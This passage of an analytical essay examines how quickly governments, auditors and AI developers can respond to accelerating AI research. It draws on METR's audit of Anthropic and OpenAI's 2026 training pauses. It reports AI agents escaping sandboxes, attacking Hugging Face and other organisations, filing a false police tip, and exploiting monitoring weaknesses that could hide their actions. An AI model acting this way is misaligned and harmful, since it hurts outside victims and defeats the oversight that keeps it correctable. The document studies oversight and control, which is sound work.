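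### Two months to report a false tip

Reporting deadlines do not limit how long a developer takes to notice a problem. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage.

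The tip would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and a false tip to the police falls far short of a catastrophic risk. A broader definition would not have solved the whole problem, because reporting deadlines depend on when the developer learns of an incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The EU's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that takes seven weeks to discover an incident and reports it the next day has therefore met all three deadlines.

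New York's wording is the strictest, because a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion. This could matter for a research trigger, where the evidence accumulates gradually. If a similar rule had applied to thresholds, Anthropic might have had to notify the state when it had reason to believe its pace had doubled, rather than when it determined that it had. Lawyers could still argue for weeks about when the evidence became strong enough.

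The Philadelphia case was also easier to detect and report than an AI research automation trigger would be. Unlike a false tip, a doubling in the pace of research is not a single event with a date and a recipient who can complain, and only the company has access to most of the evidence. If a developer can take two months to detect and report an action by one of its own models, a government that relies on the developer to report an acceleration should expect to wait at least that long.

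### What officials need besides a notice

A notice reports that something has happened, and it can be very short. An incident report in California can consist of the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An official could read an equivalent notice about a research trigger and still not know whether to do anything. A briefing has to give officials enough information to choose between courses of action, and it takes longer because it depends on people and agreements that may not be in place yet.

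A notification needs a named recipient. In California, developers submit reports through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. In New York, large developers will have to name three contacts to answer the state's questions. A state office may not be the right place to make a national security decision, so it also matters whether the office can pass the information on. In California, the SB 53 clause that lets the state share reports with the federal government covers incident reports and reports from employees, but does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use. New York's office will be able to forward both incident reports and summaries. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the office may consider the severity of an incident, any continuing risk and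 the need to coordinate with other agencies.

The recipients also need clearance to see the evidence. Anthropic redacted material on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, and officials who saw only the public version would have no more evidence than any other reader. The company already shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and with outside reviewers, so including a few officials would not expand access much. But the officials would need secure systems and rules on who else could read the material. SB 53 restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, which protects the company's secrets but could keep the reports from a specialist in another department.

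Developers and governments should agree on the metrics beforehand. An official learns little from being told that research has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 without knowing which tasks the figure covers and what period it is compared with. The EU's code usefully requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached, and they may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. If a developer expected in March to reach the next level in late 2027, and in August changed the estimate to early 2027, the AI Office could see that the date had moved up by most of a year, even if it could not yet check the reasons.

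Technical capacity takes the longest to build. The specialist bodies for testing advanced models are the AI Security Institute in the UK and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US. When the chairs of the group that drafted the European Commission's safety chapter published it in July 2025, they cited the UK institute as an example to follow because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them in person, paying well above normal government rates and speeding up recruitment. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments. Their remarks are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about current staffing. Still, a reporting deadline cannot ensure that a regulator has anyone free to understand the report.

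The UK institute has no regulation to enforce, and the US center was set up to work with developers through voluntary agreements. This may make companies more willing to talk to them. But if either body concluded that a model was dangerous, it would have to persuade the company to act or take its findings to someone with more authority.

An invented example shows how much preparation matters. Two agencies receive the same notice on 1 March.

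| Step | Prepared agency | Unprepared agency |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right official and arrange access | 1 week | 9 weeks |
| Agree on measures and analyse the evidence | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Brief the person who decides | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Ready for a decision | 29 March | 21 June |

Preparation saves 12 weeks, which at double pace equals about five and a half months of baseline progress. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would save 12 days. The 14 weeks assumed for an unprepared agency's access and analysis seem reasonable, since METR's assessment took 11 weeks even with Anthropic's cooperation and staff who already specialised in the subject. A government could save time by starting from METR's findings, if it could also see the redacted evidence.

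### Whether notification is worth much alone

A sceptic could reasonably say that notification changes nothing, because the models keep running and the research continues at the same pace after the company sends its notice. California's office has to review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a developer from training or using a model. The fines are for failing to report, making misleading statements and breaking the company's own framework. A developer could therefore comply fully while the risk rose every month. Notification might also do harm if repeated summaries rating the risk as low reassured officials who could not check them, or if a government responded to news of faster research by trying to speed it up further.

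I think the sceptic is right about a notice that nobody is ready to use. But a government cannot use its powers to inspect a model or restrict its development in response to an acceleration it does not know about, and its own lead time starts only when it finds out. Anthropic declared the threshold met 88 days after publishing its August report. If officials had received the private version's estimate on the day of publication, the unprepared agency in the example could have used those 88 days to make up almost exactly the 12 weeks it lost.

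This is a reason to notify governments before a developer meets its trigger. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences, and a private notice is about the least demanding consequence possible. A developer could send one when its best estimate of the acceleration passed 1.5, for example. These estimates are so uncertain that some notices would be false alarms. A false alarm would mean a few unnecessary meetings for officials, whereas a mistaken pause could delay a company's work by months, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a notice than for a pause.

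## External audit: METR's review of Anthropic

A government that receives a notice has only the developer's account of what happened. An external audit adds the judgement of people who do not work for the developer, but it takes much longer than a notice. METR's investigation of Anthropic in 2026 took 85 days from the start of access to publication. By then, the models whose risk METR had judged were at least 113 days old.

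### How METR did the work

METR's staff started the review on 12 August, two days before Anthropic published its August risk report, and finished on 29 October, 78 days later. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, which is about 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR published 113 days after the 15 July cut-off. It waited 28 days for access, worked for 78, and published seven days after finishing. Even if the work had taken no time, METR would have published five weeks after the cut-off.

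METR published two documents on 5 November. Its estimate of research speed in October could still inform decisions about models in training, but its judgement on the July models came too late to affect how Anthropic used them over the summer.

Anthropic gave METR the private version of the risk report and a large amount of internal data. METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measurements from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks). It also includes the compute used for each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also looked at staff numbers and AI usage, and held about 15 interviews.

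This was more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on the accuracy of Anthropic's records, and could have missed an error in how the company had tested a model.

METR's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Suppose a developer gives its staff one model in January and a better one in April, but releases them in February and August. An outsider sees a gap of six months, when the real gap was three.
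2. It compared the growth of benchmark scores before and after October 2025, and repeated the comparison under other assumptions.
3. It looked for causes. Figures on compute and staff numbers helped it to consider explanations other than AI, and the interviews showed how researchers' work had changed.
4. It weighed all this together with the internal measures it could not publish, and arrived at the estimate of a roughly doubled pace that AP (2026) reported on 5 November.
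5. It applied the evidence to the July models, which it judged to be low-risk but possibly past Anthropic's threshold.

The fourth step relied on judgement, and not everyone on the team agreed. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. More access might not have settled the matter.

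METR also had a head start because it had been reading Anthropic's risk assessments since at least its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In its May review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. It also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, and by August the private report contained at least one that METR could use to calculate an acceleration.

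### Redactions and limits on scope

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publications, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

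Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but cannot check it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged this but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His concern is reasonable. If, for instance, the figures showed that AI had made reinforcement learning research four times faster but had barely helped with pretraining, a competitor would know where to put its own agents.

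Audits of other risks may need fewer redactions. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents operating inside a company without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence that an agent misbehaved may embarrass a developer, but it is less likely to help a competitor build a better model.

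A government could avoid much of this problem by reading the unredacted version in confidence, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get it. The redactions matter less to Anthropic's board, which does not depend on the public version.

A company's control over the scope of an audit may be a more serious weakness than its control over redactions. A redacted finding may still reach the board or a regulator, but if the company drops a check before it is finished, there is no finding to share. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An outsider would need this information to verify a promise to move compute to alignment research.

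### The October review of misalignment

On 20 October, METR published its review of another chapter of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The chapter covers the possibility that a model with aims its developers did not intend could cause great harm while doing important work. Anthropic had rated this risk as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

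METR's reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have accepted the same risk rating with too much confidence.

METR's review was much smaller than the investigation of research speed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

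Their reason for agreeing matters after an AI research automation trigger. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much damage, that assurance expires as models become more capable, which happens sooner when progress is faster. If such an assurance holds for six months of progress at the baseline pace, it holds for three months, or about 91 days, at double that pace. The review came out 97 days after the cut-off date for the models, so on these assumptions it would already have been out of date as a guide to Anthropic's newest models.

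### The timetable in Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a risk report within a week of its submission to the board, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If this timetable applied to METR's reviews, and the board had the August report by the day of publication, the reviews were due by 20 September at the latest. METR published its misalignment review 30 days after that date and its review of automated research 46 days after it.

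The policy's 30-day timetable is better suited to checking a written argument than to an investigation like METR's. Specialists may be able to read a report, ask questions and record their disagreements in that time. METR spent more than twice as long on internal data and interviews, and found things that Anthropic's public report did not show. A developer that wants an investigation of this depth within 30 days would need to give the evaluators access before the 30 days begin.

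Because its policy is voluntary, Anthropic can also change the terms on which it is audited. Its August risk report lists changes since the previous report to its rules on redaction and on the governance and review of risk reports. Such changes may improve an audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could shorten an audit because they would already have access when a developer met its trigger. Amodei wants them to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to the arrangement on 12 September, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

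Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. A supervisor who is there every week can follow a decision as the bank makes it, rather than reconstruct it later from records. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because bank supervisors represent a public authority that can order a bank to correct a problem, while METR can only advise Anthropic and publish what it finds.

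Anthropic began the arrangement about a month after announcing it. On 18 September, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six evaluators. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, the open-source repository that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work was under way and proposed including both auditing and embedded evaluators in future legislation. The companies that signed the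 White House accord had also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The work has begun, but it may not have reduced any risk. The October misalignment review and the November assessment both grew out of earlier engagements, so neither shows what the new arrangement can do. It is also unclear how much more the evaluators will be able to publish. They can publish without a company veto, but Anthropic still says it cannot publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as details of compute or training.

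There is some evidence that closer outside scrutiny helps a company find problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR did not discover the fourth break-in, but Anthropic might have taken longer to find it without having to prepare evidence for outsiders.

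### Estimated lead times

A first audit would probably take longer than METR's 85 days, because METR already knew Anthropic's staff and methods. A new organisation would also have to negotiate a contract, pass security checks and learn how the company measures its models. Repeat reviews can be faster. METR (2026) took 29 days to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, from the 11 February version to publication on 12 March. Its review of the February risk report took about ten weeks.

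No public case shows how quickly embedded evaluators could report an acceleration, but a narrower investigation gives some idea. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise. Evaluators who already followed a company's measurements might also need about three weeks to investigate a sudden change in them.

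The following estimates are in weeks. The last column converts the total into months of baseline progress at double pace.

| Type of audit | Arranging access | Investigating | Reviewing and reporting | Total | Baseline progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit by a new organisation | 4 to 8 | 11 to 16 | 1 to 3 | 16 to 27 | 7 to 12 months |
| Repeat audit | 0 to 2 | 3 to 9 | 1 | 4 to 12 | 2 to 6 months |
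| Finding by embedded evaluators | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 | Up to 2 months |

These figures assume that the company cooperates. They run until the evaluators report to the people who can act, and exclude the time needed to choose and carry out a remedy. Embedded evaluators can warn the board privately before the public version is released, without waiting for the company to finish its redactions.

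If a team had already been working at Anthropic on 15 July and had needed the full four weeks, it would have reported on 12 August, the day METR actually started. Anthropic would have had the warning two days before it published its report putting the acceleration below a factor of 2, and 90 days before it declared that it had met the threshold. The team would still have faced the weaknesses in the evidence, particularly the lag in benchmark scores. It would most likely have found that research was moving roughly twice as fast, with a wide margin of error. That finding would not have proved that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it could have been enough to start preparing safeguards.

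Embedded evaluators therefore save the most time if a developer brings them in before it meets its trigger, because evaluators brought in afterwards face much the same delays as any other new auditor.

### The shortage of qualified auditors

External audits would need few people by the industry's standards. If five developers each had an audit like METR's every three months, the audits would take about 560 weeks of work a year, or roughly 12 people working full-time. Putting six evaluators in each company permanently would take 30 people.

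It is hard to find auditors who understand how developers train frontier models but do not work for one, and developers want to hire the same people. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the conflict checked the work. METR handled this openly, but similar conflicts are likely because there are so few candidates.

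Money may help to train more evaluators, but it creates a conflict of interest when it comes from the company being evaluated. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may have reason not to alarm its clients. METR avoids the direct payment but still needs companies to give it access, and has said that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

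More auditors would not solve the lack of agreed methods either. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify or disprove. Huo (2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting standards, but there are no comparable standards for assessing whether a model might try to escape human control.

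Cotra's objection is weaker for research speed, because Anthropic has stated a threshold as a doubling. An auditor still needs to know which measure counts, and METR's scores covered a narrower range of abilities than the threshold does. If a developer and its evaluators agreed in advance on the measure, the baseline period and the acceptable margin of error, the evaluators could spend less of the response window working out their method. They would have to revise the measure as models reached the top of existing tests.

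### When a company must act on a finding

METR had no power to stop Anthropic from training or using a model, and its findings did not amount to a call for a stop. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after METR published, but the timing is weak evidence that the audit forced the declaration. The company had already warned investors in its prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had presumably read METR's draft before publication, since it had to choose what to redact. The audit may have influenced the decision before publication, but there is no public evidence of how much.

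Audits can influence what companies write. METR received a revised version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report 20 days after the one it had first reviewed, and expected Anthropic to update the public version similarly. Changing how a company trains or uses its models is more expensive than revising a report, especially if competitors do not have to make the same change.

A developer could give an audit more force by deciding beforehand how it would respond to a finding. For example, it could promise that if its embedded evaluators judged that research had more likely than not doubled in speed, it would not give its research staff a new model until the board had replied to the evaluators in writing. The board could still decide to go ahead, and the evaluators could not overrule it. But if the promise were part of the developer's published safety framework, breaking it could lead to a state fine,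 as breaking a promise to notify could.

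## A voluntary pause in training: OpenAI, August and September 2026

A developer can stop training a model on its own, while an auditor can only advise it to. OpenAI paused training twice between July and September 2026, and days after announcing the second pause it delayed the release of a new model. Both pauses followed security incidents rather than an AI research automation trigger. In these incidents, OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where the company trains and tests its models. The pauses are nonetheless the best public evidence of how quickly a leading developer can stop training, how long it needs before restarting, and how much of this outsiders can check.

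### What stopped and what continued

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut it down. It then halted some inference (running existing models) for research jobs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in late July the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's announcement did not mention pretraining.

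OpenAI had already done something similar on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day OpenAI discovered the swarm, describes how the company withdrew staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI added new tests and closer monitoring, then restored limited access.

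The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, when some of the training had already resumed. OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. Many other research jobs were also waiting for staff to move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. The wait was partly due to a forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI had decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the threshold for AI self-improvement.

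Customers kept their access to OpenAI's products, and the company kept releasing models. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said in August he still expected a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By early September, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra. A pause in training mostly delays models that are still some way from release, so customers may not notice it for months.

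In the second incident, on 20 September, an agent training on an information-search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed the incident and said that it had paused work on its most advanced models. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the paused work as training, evaluation and any inference in which the models used tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, described a wider pause that covered all inference for the most capable models. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models ran as usual.

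For AI research automation, the halt to inference matters more than the halt to training, because if a developer stops only training, its existing models can still write code and run experiments for the next generation. In September, OpenAI's researchers also could not use their strongest models for at least some of that work.

On 28 September, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a release protects the public from a flawed model but does not slow automated research, because the developer can keep using the model internally.

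| Step | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models, for two weeks; the largest planned run and many research jobs, for longer | Smaller training runs, research that met the new security rules, customer products |
| September | Training, evaluation and at least tool-using inference with the most advanced models | ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other companies |
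| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Use of the models already on sale |

### How quickly OpenAI could stop

The September incident gives the clearest timings, because OpenAI published a technical report on it.

| Time since the incident | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| About 18 minutes | Staff begin to review it |
| About 2.5 hours | Staff end the training run |
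| 5 days | OpenAI discloses the incident and the pause |
| 11 days | Training resumes |
| 33 days | OpenAI announces that training has resumed |

Stopping a single run should take minutes. OpenAI had a system that should have ended this one automatically, but it failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That article counts the two and a half hours it took to stop the run from the alert rather than from the escape. Under the rules that OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert had top priority, they should have stopped the run about 45 minutes after the escape, but they took more than three times as long.

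It is less clear how long OpenAI took to decide on the wider pause. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, which means it started on the day of the incident. If it started with the announcement, it lasted only six days. Carroll's comment that inference "remains stopped" suggests that at least part of the halt came before the announcement. OpenAI therefore took at most five days to decide. In July it took no more than 11 days, since the two-week pause had begun by the end of the month.

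Both decisions were quick because staff knew that something had gone wrong. A faster pace of research does not alert staff in this way, so being able to end a run in a few hours would not have shortened the 118 days that Anthropic may have needed to declare its trigger met.

### Why restarting took longer

OpenAI needed evidence of only one escape to justify stopping, but to justify restarting, it needed evidence that an agent could not escape by any other route from any of the jobs it wanted to resume. After the July incident, it fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined the remaining jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, but others needed further changes. Four weeks after the discovery of the swarm, a significant number were still paused.

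Checking each kind of research job is slow. Suppose a laboratory has 40 kinds, and a security team needs three days to check each one. Four teams working in parallel would take 30 days, even if they found no problems. Each flaw they found would add time for a repair and a second test.

After July, OpenAI closed many of its research systems' outside connections but kept some for measurement, logging and checking users' identities. During the September pause, it used a large amount of compute to run AI agents that searched for ways out of the training environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the services still connected, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security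 problem, but had not released a new version. A laboratory that relies on outside software may therefore have to wait for others to fix flaws in it, or write its own fixes.

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and has also resumed internal use of its most advanced models. It still bars internet access during frontier training and says it will do so until it judges its safeguards sufficient. It was able to restart within 11 days partly because it no longer tried to make internet access safe for these models. A developer whose training depends on live websites would have had to wait longer or change its training.

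OpenAI also lost more than the 11 days on the run that had caused the incident. Although the reward system already penalised this kind of escape, OpenAI decided to abandon that run and start a new one with more alignment measures. If the abandoned run had been three weeks old, for example, OpenAI would have needed another three weeks, on top of the 11 days, to reach the same point.

Even a careful restart may not keep agents contained. The September escape happened 33 days after OpenAI had described its new protections, and Kahn takes it as a sign that they were insufficient. OpenAI completed the first pause, but it was only partly effective because the company still had not contained its agents. OpenAI did notice the September escape within 15 minutes and considered it less severe than the earlier incidents.

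A pause after an AI research automation trigger would be harder to end than this one. Engineers can test whether they have closed a gap in a network, but they have no comparable test of whether people can safely manage research at twice the old pace. The effect of OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical level of self-improvement therefore depends heavily on which safeguards it would consider adequate for restarting.

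OpenAI returned to this problem on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can surpass them. They also propose requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair if each developer judges its own demonstration, as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October. The requirement would constrain developers if somebody else could reject their evidence.

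### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total figure. If its research was moving at twice the baseline pace, a complete two-week stop would have lost four weeks of baseline progress. The actual loss was presumably less, because smaller runs and other research continued.

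The burden of monitoring will last longer. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and research job in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at or above the level of one called Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word. Anything that looks suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

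OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 additional units of compute for every 100 units of inference compute it monitors, though the ratio varies considerably from one kind of job to another. If OpenAI had only 100 units for both, the model would get about 83 and do about 17% less work. Over 12 weeks, that loss would equal that of a two-week stop. A developer that intends to keep its safeguards may therefore lose less work to the pause than to the safeguards.

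The pauses also came when OpenAI was under commercial pressure. 刘 cites reports that its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that the company was growing more slowly than Anthropic. This gave OpenAI reason both to keep the pauses short and to present an unwelcome delay as a responsible choice.

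### Telling a safety pause from a failed run

In August, commenters whom 刘 quotes wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could easily tell the difference. Others asked what evidence the public would see that the company had secured its systems. A shortage of compute could also explain the pause, since a company that needs more chips to serve its customers may have to postpone a large training run.

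These explanations would leave different traces inside the company:

| Evidence | Safety pause | Failed run | Compute shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's results before the stop | As good as expected | Disappointing | As good as expected |
| What came just before the decision | A security incident or a worrying test | Poor results | Rising demand or lost capacity |
| Use of the freed chips | Security tests, safety research, or none | Other attempts to improve the model | Mainly customer products |
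| What changes before the restart | Safeguards | Data or training method | Amount of compute |

No single row of the table is enough to show whether this was a safety pause. A careful company would find other work for its chips during a safety pause, so busy chips would be weak evidence either way. OpenAI's decision to abandon the run behind the September incident fits both a safety pause and a failed run. To tell which it was, an evaluator would need the run's results from before 20 September and the records of who decided to end it and why.

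The public evidence favours the security explanation for the two pauses. Hugging Face was a real victim outside the company, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, OpenAI also stopped inference and evaluations, and it would have had no reason to do that because of a single failed training run. A compute shortage is unlikely to explain a halt of 11 days at most, because new capacity usually takes longer to arrive. Brotli's developers have published a record of the flaw that OpenAI reported to them, so outsiders can confirm at least one result of the security work.

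The case is weaker for the largest planned run. OpenAI said that it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting, but the run would also have been expensive, and the company's losses were growing, so it could have waited to save money. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it would have been useful to look cautious. The company could have supported its explanation by showing evaluators test results for both the new model and its predecessor. For instance, if the new model completed many more tasks but took unauthorised actions in 4% of tests rather than 1%, safety would be a convincing reason for the delay. If it was barely more capable than the old one, OpenAI might have held it back even without safety concerns.

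A company's reason for pausing matters, even though a model that is not training poses less risk whatever the reason. A government that relies on voluntary pauses needs to know whether a developer would stop a run that was going well. Competitors also need to know this when deciding whether to join a pause, as Altman has proposed they do.

The end of a pause is even harder for outsiders to check than its cause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for 22 days the public had reason to think that the pause was still in force. Outsiders must also take the repairs largely on trust. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood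 had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without the company's help. In September, the research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have attempted another intrusion on the 19th and 20th, as Kahn reports. But they can do this only when an agent leaves traces on someone else's systems, which doesn't happen in a training run that never connects to the internet.

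Evaluators inside the company could check a pause with fairly little sensitive information. The software that assigns jobs to chips records when each job starts, how many chips it uses and when it ends. An evaluator could use those records to confirm that no reinforcement learning run above an agreed size took place between two dates, without seeing the training method or the data. The company could leave a cluster out of the records, so the evaluator would also have to compare them with electricity use and bills from cloud providers. If OpenAI had arranged such a check before July, the evaluators could have confirmed the start of each pause within days and reported the October restart when it happened.

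## A delay and a waiting period: Anthropic, November 2026

Anthropic announced restrictions on its own work on 30 November 2026, 20 days after declaring that it had met its AI research automation trigger. No incident prompted them, whereas OpenAI paused training because its agents had escaped. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model and stopped the general release of new frontier models. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model before using it to improve later ones. Only the waiting period directly limits what AI contributes to AI research.

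### What Anthropic restricted

| Measure | What Anthropic will not do | What it can still do | What would extend the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Start pretraining its next generation of models before January | Continue other research, including work on models it has already pretrained | Unsatisfactory progress on safety and security by January |
| Release pause | Put new frontier models on general release | Sell its current models and use new ones internally | Misuse classifiers that still fall short; there is no fixed end date |
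| Waiting period | Use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models, for 14 days after training it | Test the model, use it for other work, and do capabilities research with older models | A decision by Anthropic to lengthen it |

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted better alignment and better security for the next model's weights. The delay is "at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If pretraining starts on 1 January, a six-week delay means it was originally planned for 20 November. If it was planned for the beginning of November, the delay is nearly nine weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that the current Claude models remain available, so customers will not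 notice the delay for some time.

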